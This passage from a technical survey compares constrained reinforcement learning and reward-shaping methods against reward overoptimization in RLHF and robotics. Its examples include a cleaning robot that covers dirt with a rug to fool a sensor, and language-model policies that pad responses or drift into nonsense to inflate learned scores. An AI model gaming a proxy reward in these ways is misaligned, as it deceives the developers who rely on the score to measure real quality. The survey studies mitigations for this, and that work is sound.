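Under the fixed weight, the learned score drops by a third, which gives a developer who monitors it some warning. Under the constraint, the learned score doesn't change, while the true value falls by two thirds. With the stronger task reward, the policy replaces A and B, which the reference policy favored, with D and enough of E to keep the average at 7.

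Closeness to the reference policy had kept the true value at 4.0. Multiplying the task reward by 5 with the KL penalty coefficient κ fixed has the same effect as dividing κ by 5, so the policy drifts further from the reference. If the developer had also multiplied κ by 5, or had capped the KL divergence instead of penalizing it, the constrained policy would not have changed. A constraint directly protects only the quantity it restricts, so a floor on the learned score keeps that score from falling below the floor, however heavily the task reward is weighted. It protects the true value only to the extent that the reward model has correctly judged the outputs that meet the floor and that the task reward then favors.

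## What do safe reinforcement learning experiments show when the cost is known exactly?

When a simulator counts violations exactly, training with a Lagrange multiplier usually ends close to the chosen limit. The fixed penalty weight that would achieve the same result differs from task to task. The multiplier also has problems that are not caused by model error. It reacts late, so the number of violations can swing above and below the limit during training, and on hard tasks the policy may meet the limit by barely doing the task.

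Most of these experiments use simulated robots. The experiments put an upper limit d on a cost instead of a lower limit on a score, but the mathematics is the same. The simulator detects directly whether a robot has touched an obstacle, so there is no learned score to exploit. If a trained policy exceeds the limit, the optimizer is the cause.

### The primal-dual algorithm

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The developer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

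The primal-dual algorithm does this by updating the policy (the primal variable) and the fine (the dual variable, or multiplier λ) together. One round goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the task reward and cost of every step.
2. Estimate the average cost per episode, J_C.
3. Update the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning to increase the task reward minus λ times the cost.
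4. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + K (J_C − d)).

K is the multiplier's step size. With a limit of 25, an average cost of 60 and K = 0.01, λ rises by 0.35. If the cost later drops to 15, λ falls by 0.1 per round. The maximum with zero stops λ from going negative, because a negative λ would reward the policy for incurring cost.

Step 3 is what a weighted penalty does, so the two methods differ only in step 4. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) proves that a version of this algorithm converges to a policy within the limit, provided that the multiplier λ changes much more slowly than the policy and that training can't get stuck at a policy whose cost is too high. The slow multiplier lets the proof treat λ as constant while the policy settles. But *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel,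 2020) points out that it also means many policies may violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

Their own implementation divides the combined policy update by 1 + λ, so a large multiplier doesn't cause a huge change in the policy. It also predicts future reward and future cost with separate networks, because a single network trained on the weighted sum would become out of date whenever λ changed.

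### Delay and oscillation

The multiplier λ adds up past violations, so it lags behind the current cost. Suppose the cost starts at 60 and the limit is 25. λ keeps rising while the cost is above 25, even if the cost is already falling fast. It peaks just as the cost reaches 25, so the policy keeps reducing the cost far below the limit. λ then falls until the cost climbs back to 25. Because λ is at its lowest at that point, the cost overshoots again. The two curves are a quarter of a cycle apart. Stooke and colleagues saw such oscillations, or an overshoot that took a long time to settle, in most of the simulated tasks they tried.

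Engineers call a controller that responds only to accumulated error an integral controller. The usual remedy is PID control, which adds a proportional term and a derivative term. Stooke and colleagues replaced step 4 with

Δ = J_C − d

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D max(0, J_C − previous J_C))

The proportional term, K_P Δ, depends on the current violation, so it starts to shrink as soon as the cost does. The derivative term is positive when the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit, and is zero when the cost is falling. The integral term is still needed because without it, λ would be zero whenever the cost held steady at the limit, and optimizing the task reward would push the cost back up.

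The proportional term works like friction on a weight hanging from a spring. If x stands for the policy's parameters and g for the size of the violation, Stooke and colleagues showed that training in very small steps follows

x″ + (A + β ∇g ∇gᵀ) x′ + α g ∇g = 0

where α and β are the strengths of the integral and proportional terms, and A depends on how the objective and the constraint curve. The last term pulls x back towards the limit, as a spring would, and the bracket is the friction. The matrix ∇g ∇gᵀ is never negative, so the proportional term can only add friction.

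On a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, proportional control damped the oscillations and kept task reward high at cost limits from 50 to 200. Raising the integral term alone also removed the oscillations but lowered the final task reward. With that setting, the multiplier jumped between extremes, and in many rounds the policy learned almost nothing about the task.

Stooke and colleagues also tested the effect of rescaling the task reward. In theory, the multiplier changes in proportion to the reward and the solution stays the same. They trained a simple robot with a cost limit of 25 and its rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10, and the three runs went very differently. With rewards ten times larger, the controller behaved as if all its settings were ten times smaller, and the multiplier still hadn't reached its full value when training ended. Rescaling the cost part of each update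 to match the size of the reward part made the three runs nearly identical. The solution to the constrained problem is therefore protected against stronger task rewards, but a training run of fixed length gets that protection only if the multiplier can change fast enough.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates the disturbances acting on the cost and compensates for them. The classic and PID updates are special cases of this controller. The paper reports less oscillation, but only in simulation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls oscillation the serious issue hidden by the Lagrangian method's simplicity.

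### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, dropped the running multiplier. At every update, their method, CPO, looks for the policy with the highest estimated task reward among those that stay within a KL divergence δ of the current policy and have an estimated cost of at most d. For small steps, reward and cost are roughly linear in the network's parameters and the KL divergence is roughly quadratic, so this constrained problem takes little computation to solve. The solution includes a multiplier, which CPO computes afresh each time instead of accumulating, so there is no lag. If the current policy is so far over the limit that no nearby policy meets it, CPO uses that update only to reduce cost.

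The method comes with a bound on how far one update can break the limit:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor and ε measures how much the new policy's actions can change expected future cost in the worst state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound allows the cost to exceed its limit by up to 1,400ε. This is too loose to be a useful guarantee, so in practice CPO depends on the quality of its estimates.

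In the original experiments, simulated robots had to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrow zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. Those estimates were good enough for CPO to keep the cost close to the limit through most of training. A primal-dual baseline usually ended within the limit but over- and undershot it on the way. With a simulated four-legged "ant", the baseline worked well until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the multiplier it needed rose faster than the algorithm could raise it. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations with the simplest robot, but could make it lose much of its task reward.

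### Safety Gym

Two years later, results on a larger benchmark reversed that ranking. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, which has 18 constrained environments built from three robots, three tasks and two difficulty levels. The robots move to a goal, press buttons or push a box through clutter that changes position every episode. Each step with an unsafe contact adds a cost of 1, and the experiments set a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode.

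The experiments compared PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that ignore cost, with versions of both that add a multiplier, and with CPO. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that plain PPO scores 1.

| Algorithm | Final task reward | Final cost above the limit | Average cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
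| TRPO with multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The multipliers removed about 97 percent of the excess cost, and CPO removed about 40 percent. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors, and infer that these environments are harder than the ones in which CPO was originally tested. They also left out a learned failure predictor that the 2017 version used to tighten the constraint, although CPO came close to the limit without it in the 2017 tests.

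The low cost came with much lower task reward. Policies trained with a multiplier earned a quarter to a third of the reward that plain PPO earned. For the four-legged robot, the fraction was 0 with PPO and 0.054 with TRPO, although the same robot learned to walk well when training ignored cost. A robot that makes no progress rarely hits anything, so its low cost doesn't show that it learned to do the task safely. Some loss of reward is expected when cost is limited, but nobody knows the best achievable reward in these environments, so the benchmark can't separate the necessary loss from poor optimization. Ray and colleagues used three runs per environment and tuned the settings by hand, and they warn against treating the results as each method's best.

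Later work has tried to combine CPO's quick response with better reliability. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) observes that methods like CPO can oscillate around the limit, that penalty methods can settle on the wrong policy, and that Lagrangian methods can do both. Its algorithm, C-TRPO, measures the distance between policies differently, so that every policy it considers in an update is within the limit. *CSPO* (2026) describes the resulting updates as conservative but stable near the limit. C-TRPO still needs a recovery step like CPO's for when estimation errors push the policy over the limit.

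### Fixed weights and learned multipliers

Tessler and colleagues made the most direct early comparison. Six simulated robots had to move forward while using, on average, less than 25 percent of the available motor torque. They trained each robot separately with each of four fixed weights on torque (0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100) and with a multiplier that started at zero. For each robot, the table compares the multiplier with the fixed weight that gave the most reward within the limit.

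| Robot | Best fixed weight within the limit | Torque and reward with that weight | Torque and reward with the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 100 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24.0%, 72.7 |
| Walker2d | 0 | 24.6%, 3,364 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 0.1 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | none | – | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 0.1 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

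No fixed weight worked in every environment. A weight of 0.1 was reasonable for Ant, but it left HalfCheetah standing still and failed to keep Swimmer or Humanoid within the limit. The multiplier kept the cost at most two percentage points above the limit every time, and for Swimmer and HalfCheetah it also kept far more of the task reward.

The multiplier's advantage is less clear than it looks, though. Three of the six multiplier runs finished slightly above 25 percent. On Walker2d, the multiplier hurt performance, since training with no penalty stayed within the limit and earned more than five times the reward. The weights 0.1 and 100 also differ by a factor of 1,000, and a developer who tried a few values in between might have done much better. On Humanoid, a weight of 100 on torque gave a higher torque than a weight of zero, which shows that training doesn't reach the optimum that theory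 assumes.

A finer search can still be difficult because the useful range of weights may be narrow. In the ant version of the circle task, Achiam and colleagues found that the robot accumulated huge costs with a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5. Tessler and colleagues suggest that one reason is that task reward is low early in training, so a penalty large enough for a skilled policy can outweigh the reward an unskilled one earns and keep it from learning. A multiplier that starts at zero gives the policy some time to learn the task before the penalty grows.

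The search for penalty weights also gets harder with every added requirement. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained video game characters to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 percent of the time, staying out of lava 99 percent of the time, and avoiding running out of energy 99 percent of the time. They tried seven penalty weights per requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent for every combination.

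| Requirements | Agents trained | Agents that met them and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

They then used multipliers, with costs that record only whether a behavior occurred. The threshold is then a rate, such as 99 percent, which a designer can choose without knowing the reward scale. The agent could handle each requirement by itself, but with five at once it met them all and ignored the goal, much like the four-legged robot in Safety Gym. They fixed this by adding a sixth constraint, that the agent reach its goal in 99 percent of episodes, and using its multiplier to scale up the main reward as well. The agent then did the task and met the other five requirements.

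The multipliers weren't enough on their own, and the developer had to know what success rate to require. The comparison with fixed weights is also uneven, because each agent in the weight search trained for 3 million steps, while the agents with five constraints trained for 10 million. Still, the 343 failed agents used about a billion steps in total.

Roy and colleagues also tested an impossible constraint. For 7.5 million steps, they required an agent never to touch the ground. The multiplier and the policy updates kept growing, and performance collapsed. It did not recover even after they replaced the requirement with a feasible one. Forcing the weights on the task and the constraints to sum to 1 prevented the collapse.

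Recent work still finds that the best weight depends on the environment. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed multipliers between 0.3 and 1,000 and, in each environment, selected the one with the fewest violations among those that didn't clearly reduce task reward. The selected multiplier was 0.3 in DarkRoom and 1 in PointGoal, both navigation tasks. The paper's adaptive multiplier was also tuned, because the sweep determined its upper bound and step size in every environment.

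### Convergence of averages and of the final policy

When a guarantee covers only the average over a run, as that of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues does, the last policy can be much worse than that average.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has no reward model, no neural network and no noise. One variable, x, tries to increase the product xy while the other, y, tries to decrease it, much as a policy and a multiplier pull in opposite directions. The solution is x = y = 0. With a step size of 0.1, the updates are

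x ← x + 0.1y

y ← y − 0.1x

Each round multiplies the pair's distance from the solution by √1.01, so the pair spirals outwards. If it starts at distance 1, it is about 12 away after 500 rounds. The average of all the points visited is 0.22 away, because points on opposite sides of the solution cancel.

Their remedy is an "optimistic" update, which adjusts each variable using a prediction of the other's next value. For the multiplier, the update replaces the current violation g with 2g minus the previous violation. Ignoring the floor at zero, these steps add up over many rounds to the sum of all violations plus one extra copy of the latest. This is integral control with an equal amount of proportional control, so the optimistic multiplier is close to a special case of the 2020 PID rule, though it was derived differently.

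The 2026 work adds a proof about the last policy. If the objective includes a KL penalty, some policy meets every constraint with room to spare, and each update is exact, then the distance to the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. This distance combines the KL divergence between the best policy and the current one with the squared error in the multiplier. For neural networks, the proof guarantees only that training approaches a neighborhood of the solution, whose size depends on the errors in each update.

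Li and colleagues also give an example with two possible answers. The first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns nothing, but the policy may give the first at most 30 percent of the time. Ordinary updates kept oscillating, while optimistic ones settled. However, both step sizes were 0.6, which is large. A linear approximation around the solution suggests that ordinary updates would also settle if both step sizes were below about 0.24, because of the KL penalty. In their language-model experiment, which uses learned costs, they also deliberately chose aggressive step sizes to make the ordinary method unstable. Optimism therefore makes training less sensitive to the step size, and it may matter less to a developer who can use small steps.

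### A cost that equals the gap between proxy and true reward

The robot experiments use the task reward as given and test only whether the policy stays within the limit. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) examined a case where the task reward is a flawed proxy but the cost is exact.

A cleaning robot moves around a 5-by-5 grid with four units of dirt and a disposal bin. The proxy reward is a cheap sensor's count of the cells that don't look dirty, which starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward is the number of units the robot delivers to the bin, at most 4. The robot can vacuum up a unit and carry it to the bin, or throw a rug over the dirt, which takes one action and raises the sensor's count just as much.

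The robot trained on the proxy alone ended with a proxy score of 23 and a true reward of 0. A second robot was trained with a penalty of weight 2 on a cost signal, which adds 1 for every unit covered and 1 if the episode ends with the robot still carrying dirt. It also scored 23 on the proxy, but it delivered two units and covered none.

In this environment the cost measures the proxy's error exactly. A delivered unit adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the true reward. A unit that the robot covers, or picks up and never delivers, adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the cost. In every episode, then,

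gain in proxy = true reward + cost

Subtracting λ times the cost from both sides shows what the penalty does:

gain in proxy − λ × cost = true reward − (λ − 1) × cost

If the penalty weight is below 1, the robot still gains reward by hiding dirt. At exactly 1 it trains on the true reward, and at 2 it loses a point for each unit it hides. This calculation leaves out discounting and some extra rewards that guided the robot towards dirt. Any weight above 1 discourages hiding dirt, so there is no need to use a multiplier to find a suitable weight. Osei trained with a fixed penalty and set no limit on the cost, although the paper's title includes the word "constrained".

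That penalty can't account for all of the improvement from 0 to 2. The second robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which the first robot never received. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true reward fell back towards that of the proxy-only robot, with or without the penalty. A run with demonstrations and no penalty would have helped to separate the two effects.

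The results also come from a single layout and one final episode per robot. Osei reports proxy gains of 2 and 3 for two robots that started from the same layout and both finished at 23, so the gains should have been equal. The penalized robot had a cost of 1 in that episode. Since it covered nothing, it must have ended the episode carrying a unit of dirt, although the paper's discussion describes its policy as free of this behavior.

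Osei derives a guarantee for a real constraint. If the robot can never exceed a total cost of K in an episode, the true reward is at least the proxy gain minus K in every episode, not just on average. No experiment trained a robot under such a constraint. A robot that does nothing also satisfies the guarantee, since its proxy gain, true reward and cost are all zero.

This result holds only because Osei wrote the cost by hand, knowing both ways the robot could fool the sensor. If the robot could also fool the sensor in a third way, by blinding it, the proxy would rise while the true reward and the cost stayed the same, so a limit on the cost would not prevent this.

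## Does training to a reward threshold instead of a maximum prevent overoptimization?

Training to a threshold can prevent overoptimization if the threshold is close to the learned score at which the true value peaks, but the result also depends on how the policy reaches that score. In the first direct test, which used a small model and simple automatic rewards, training to a threshold beat ordinary reward maximization. In a later test with reward models trained on preferences, the constraint held the learned score near the threshold, but the true value kept changing.

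The robot experiments could use preset cost limits because a developer can decide how many collisions are acceptable. A learned score has no such natural limit, so the developer has to measure how far it can rise before it stops tracking the true value.

### Measuring the proxy points

Moskovitz and colleagues ran the first test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They trained it to write the next line in conversations from DailyDialog, a dataset of everyday dialogue. Two rewards scored the model's line by its similarity to the line in the dataset. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches, allowing for synonyms. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 otherwise.

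Moskovitz and colleagues used the average of six other automatic metrics as a substitute for the true value. Three measure overlap with the dataset's line, and three measure variety and length. They wanted a metric that would rise and then fall as training increased either reward, and did not intend it as a model of human preferences.

To find the proxy points, they trained ten policies with PPO and no KL penalty, five on METEOR alone and five on intent alone, and measured the evaluation score during training. The score peaked and then fell in both cases. The reward values at these two peaks don't make a good pair of thresholds, though, because the rewards are correlated. Training on METEOR also changes the intent score, so each run follows only one path through the possible combinations of the two rewards, and the best combination may lie off that path.

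An invented formula shows how the peak can shift. Let x and y be the two scores, and suppose

evaluation = x + y − ½x² − ½y² − ½xy

The last term means that both rewards encourage the same flaw. When either score is 0, the evaluation peaks with the other at 1. But raising both scores to 1 gives an evaluation of only 0.5, no better than raising just one. The evaluation is highest, at about 0.67, when x = y = 2/3.

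Moskovitz and colleagues estimated the joint peak by fitting a degree-10 polynomial surface to the measurements from all ten runs. They ignored regions with little data and took the highest remaining point, a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48, which no single run had reached. The fit is rough because a full polynomial of that degree in two variables has 66 coefficients, and the runs supplied about 200 measurements, all located along the runs' paths. Still, the peak stayed in the same region when they used only a quarter of the measurements, and thresholds from the joint surface worked better in training than those from the two separate peaks.

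### Five training objectives

The experiment compared two methods that use no Lagrange multiplier on the scores with three that do.

| Method | What it maximizes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Fixed weighted sum of the two scores | KL divergence within a budget |
| PPO-SAT | Minus the weighted squared distance of each score from its proxy point | Nothing else |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the reference policy | Each score at or above its proxy point (floor) |
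| All-PPO | Fixed weighted sum of the two scores | Each score at or below its proxy point (ceiling), and KL divergence within a budget |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the reference policy | Each score at its proxy point (target) |

For μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, each policy update follows a mixture of three signals:

(2 − w₁ − w₂) × closeness + w₁ × METEOR + w₂ × intent

The weights w₁ and w₂ come from the multipliers. They stay between 0 and 1 under a floor, and between −1 and 1 under a target. When a score is below its threshold, its weight rises towards 1, and the weight on closeness falls by the same amount. If both scores stay below their thresholds for long enough, the weight on closeness reaches 0. If both are well above their targets, ξ-PPO can give closeness a weight of up to 4 while it pushes the scores back down.

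### Results with GPT-2

Each method ran for 128,000 training steps with five random seeds. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. Under μ-PPO, the intent score kept rising past its proxy point, which is allowed because the constraint sets only a minimum. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that this may explain the small difference.

All-PPO stayed below its ceilings but did worse than the other two constrained methods. Its objective pushes the scores up while its constraints push them down, and its multipliers and scores swung widely during training. In principle a ceiling is the most direct guard against very high scores, so All-PPO's worse performance is probably due more to the optimizer than to the ceilings.

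ξ-PPO's results depended on where the thresholds were set. When Moskovitz and colleagues lowered them by 10 percent, the evaluation score rose faster at first, because the policy met the easier targets sooner and could then move back towards the reference model, but the score levelled off lower. When they raised the thresholds by 10 percent, training put no weight on closeness to the reference model and optimized the rewards past the point where they were useful. The mixing formula drives that weight to zero when the policy can't reach a target, which makes training much like ordinary reward maximization.

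ξ-PPO was more stable than PPO when both were trained for three times the original length, with three seeds each. PPO's weights suited the original length. In one of ξ-PPO's three runs, however, control failed after about twice the original length, the METEOR score fell below its target, and the evaluation score fell with it.

It is less clear how well these results apply to RLHF. Neither reward was a preference model, and METEOR isn't learned at all. Both need a human-written line for comparison, which a chatbot's reward model doesn't have. The evaluation metric is also a weak guide to quality. In one sample conversation, a doctor tells a patient that an examination is necessary, and the model has to write the patient's answer. All-PPO asked about the most important step of a quest and scored 0.63. ξ-PPO asked about fever, a question better suited to the doctor than the patient, and scored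 0.70. The experiment shows that a policy trained to the peak of a metric can stay near that peak, but not that this improves conversation.

### Searching for the thresholds in a single run

Ten exploratory runs take a lot of compute, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find the thresholds during training. They used Nelder–Mead, a search method that uses a function's values but not its slope. With two thresholds, it keeps three candidate pairs, which form a triangle when plotted. ξ-PPO trains the policy to each pair in turn and measures the evaluation score there. The search then replaces the worst pair, usually with a point on the opposite side of the line between the other two, and the triangle gradually moves towards a peak in the evaluation score.

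The starting triangle had to lie near the reference model's scores. Otherwise the search produced pairs that no policy could reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. If the policy had not reached a pair after an eighth of the total training steps, the procedure stopped pursuing that pair and evaluated the policy as it was.

One search performed well and took 256,000 steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ξ-PPO including its ten exploratory runs. However, some searches ended at a local peak, and the range of reachable pairs was small enough that the first triangle had a fair chance of containing a good one. With BLEU, another measure of word overlap, as a third reward, the search beat PPO with a third of the total steps. That comparison is less informative because BLEU was already one of the six metrics in the evaluation score.

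To save time, the search stored the evaluation score for each pair of learned scores it reached and reused it for any later pair within 5 percent. Both this reuse and the fitted surface assume that policies with the same learned scores have about the same true value.

### A retest with learned reward models

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ξ-PPO in a setting much closer to ordinary RLHF. They trained a gold model based on Llama3-8B on 57,000 preference pairs and used it to relabel 30,000 pairs. They then trained proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on those labels. The policy started from the chat model Alpaca-7B.

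To set the one threshold needed for a single reward model, Dai and colleagues ran unconstrained PPO several times, noted the proxy score at which the gold score began to fall, and used the most conservative of these values as the target. The constrained policy kept its proxy score near the target, but its gold score continued to change. They concluded that the proxy score alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimization occurs. Constrained training was also the least stable method they tried, and response lengths varied unpredictably.

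The changing lengths suggest what was going on. A single number can't pin down a policy, and many different policies share the same average score. Suppose that a response has some real quality q and some padding p, and that the reward model mistakenly counts padding as quality:

learned score = q + p

true value = q − p

In the run that sets the threshold, the policy raises quality from 0 to 2 before it starts to pad. The true value peaks at a learned score of 2, so 2 becomes the target. A second run can reach the same target with q = 1 and p = 1, for a true value of 0, or with padding alone, for a true value of −2. It can also drift from a true value of 2 to −2 while the learned score stays at 2.

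Gao and colleagues had already found that the gold score peaks at a higher proxy score when training includes a KL penalty. This is because the penalty left the gold score at each KL distance unchanged but widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. A threshold taken from unpenalized runs, as in both constrained experiments, would therefore be too low for a penalized run in that setting. That is the safer direction to be wrong in, but in other settings the threshold could be too high.

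The closeness objective should prevent the decline in gold score. With exact optimization, only one policy reaches the target with the least KL divergence, and its gold score is fixed, so the changing gold score means that training had not settled on that policy. The implementation may be partly responsible. Dai and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and they replaced the smooth function that bounds the multiplier with simple clipping because the original responded too slowly for their short runs. A more careful setup might have done better, since multiplier settings matter a lot even when the constrained quantity is exact. Still, the result shows that holding the learned score steady isn't enough to stop the true value from changing.

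### Keeping the policy where the reward model is reliable

Dai and colleagues proposed restricting which responses the policy can produce without capping the score. Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), uses a reward model that outputs the usual score and also predicts the next token in the responses it was trained on. BSPO treats a token as unsupported if its predicted probability, given the preceding text, is less than 1 in 10,000.

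The value model, which estimates how much reward will follow from the text so far, then learns a very low value, −15, for any text that ends in an unsupported token, so the policy learns to avoid such tokens. The learned value of supported tokens doesn't change as long as the policy uses only those tokens, whereas a KL penalty also discourages unusual responses that the reward model can score accurately. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealized version of this procedure converges to the highest-scoring policy that uses only supported tokens.

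To check whether unsupported tokens indicate unreliable scores, they paired each response from ordinary PPO training with the initial model's response to the same prompt. They then counted how often the proxy and gold models scored the same response higher.

| Repeat | Agreement, all tokens supported | Agreement, some tokens unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% |

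Agreement on supported responses was about as high as on the reward model's test set, while agreement on unsupported ones was not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Timing could explain part of that difference, because unsupported responses became more common later in training, when PPO had had longer to find the proxy's errors.

BSPO kept the number of unsupported tokens low, and with all three reward models in the main experiments, its proxy and gold scores rose together. It reached the highest gold scores of the methods tested and avoided overoptimization at KL distances where policies with an ordinary KL penalty had already begun to get worse. A separate test used GPT-4o as the judge and did not include the constrained method. In that test, the BSPO policy beat the initial model in 62 percent of comparisons after 158 steps, while plain PPO had fallen to 47 percent.

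BSPO constrains the kind of text that the policy writes. Within the supported region, training still maximizes the learned score without limit. The reward model gets about a quarter of the comparisons there wrong, so the policy can still exploit some errors. The token test can also miss an exploit made of ordinary words, such as the "Okay" that opened most replies in Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment.

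### Stopping early

A developer who knows the proxy point could also stop training when the policy reaches it. With one reward, this has an advantage over a constraint. If the developer uses the policy from the same run that measured the proxy point, there is no second run that might take a different path, and no further training during which the policy could change while its score stays constant. Moskovitz and colleagues object that several rewards usually peak at different times, so no single stopping point suits them all. That is a good reason to prefer constraints for several rewards, but it doesn't apply to an experiment with one.

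Stopping safely without measuring the true reward can mean giving up much of the reward that training could have achieved. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a rule that assumes a limit on how far the learned reward can point away from the true one, and stops training once continuing could lower the true reward. In small simulated environments, the rule prevented overoptimization in every case but gave up an average of 10 to 44 percent of the achievable reward, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the two rewards were nearly aligned, but stopping also matters least in that case.

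A rule can be less cautious when the true value is measured regularly. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated a computing platform that runs many training jobs at once. Sixty percent of the simulated RLHF runs overoptimized, and the rest kept improving. Their rule stops a run after two consecutive drops in an outside evaluation score and keeps the best saved version. It caught 99 percent of the overoptimizing runs, and 98 percent of the runs it stopped were overoptimizing. Stopping every RLHF run at a fixed point was right only 57 percent of the time. A rule that stopped runs when the training loss leveled off missed more than half of the overoptimizing runs.

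These numbers come from artificial training curves with a clean rise and fall, so they are probably optimistic for real runs. Early stopping saved 24 percent of the planned computation with an evaluation after every 5 percent of training, but less than 1 percent with one after every 30 percent. The failure of the fixed stopping point also matters for thresholds, because it shows how badly a limit taken from one run can fit another.

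### Rewards that level off

Another option is to change the reward so that very high scores earn little or nothing extra. Fu, Zhao and colleagues tested several versions of this with Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025). The simplest was a cap, min(s, 5), which treats every score s above 5 as a 5.

This cap is closely related to the per-output constraint, because

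min(s, 5) = 5 − max(0, 5 − s)

Maximizing a reward capped at 5 is the same as minimizing the average shortfall below 5, so scores above 5 can't offset lower ones. The cap works more like a floor than a ceiling because it doesn't push high scores back down. In the experiment, capping the reward had much the same effect as raising the KL penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. Both limited the learned score and improved the win rate against the starting model.

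Fu and colleagues' preferred method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses a smooth curve:

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(s_ref − s))

In this formula, s is the score of the policy's response and s_ref is the score of a reference model's response to the same prompt. The formula gives the Bradley–Terry probability that the policy's response would beat the reference response. Subtracting s_ref also removes the arbitrary zero point of learned scores. The curve is steepest when the two scores are equal. When the policy's response leads by 4 points, the slope is about a fourteenth as steep, so the incentive to raise the score further is weak but never zero.

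The next table shows length-adjusted win rates against the starting model after one pass through the training data, with a language model as the judge.

| Reward in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unmodified score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
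| PAR | 70.8% |

The policy trained on the unmodified score ended up writing nonsense. Asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it wrote a paragraph about "captivating cosmic threads". Training on the clipped score did no better, although that score has an upper limit at any given moment. This is probably because the limit depends on the running mean, which rises with the policy's scores. A cap removes the incentive to keep raising the score only if the cap stays fixed. In a second pass through the data, the rescaled and averaged rewards also began to fail, while PAR's win rate held steady.

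The experiment also roughly indicates where to set a threshold. The reward model's predicted probability of winning tracked the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points over the reference response. Beyond that, higher predictions were a much weaker sign of quality. A developer with a different reward model would have to measure this cutoff again.

PAR helped much less with GRPO, a training method that compares several responses to the same prompt. With Llama3.1-8B and the unmodified score, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 while the learned score kept rising. With PAR, the win rate still fell, but ended near 0.62. This may be because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If all the responses in a group are on the flat part of the curve, their rewards differ very little, and the division makes those small differences large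 again.

Some of PAR's benefit with PPO may also have little to do with overoptimization. Fu and colleagues think that bounded rewards help mainly by keeping the value model stable. On Gemma2-9B, for example, training on the unmodified score eventually made the learned score itself collapse, so PPO was failing to optimize the reward model rather than optimizing it too hard. PAR's best saved model was only a little better than the best one from ordinary training. PAR's main advantage is that the policy stays good for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

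### The threshold and the closeness objective

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO differ from ordinary PPO in two ways, because they set thresholds on the scores and they also make closeness to the reference policy the objective. It is hard to tell from the GPT-2 experiment which change helped more.

The two other methods that used the proxy points, PPO-SAT and All-PPO, did not make closeness the objective, and both did worse. Their results are only limited evidence for making closeness the objective, because All-PPO was unstable and PPO-SAT's formula has a flaw. The formula penalizes the squared distance between each output's score and the target, but an output's intent score can only be 0 or 1. With a target of 0.48, the penalty is 0.52² = 0.27 for a 1 and 0.48² = 0.23 for a 0. As written, the formula slightly favors getting the intent wrong every time over getting it right 48 percent of the time. PPO-SAT's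 poor result is therefore weak evidence about thresholds in general.

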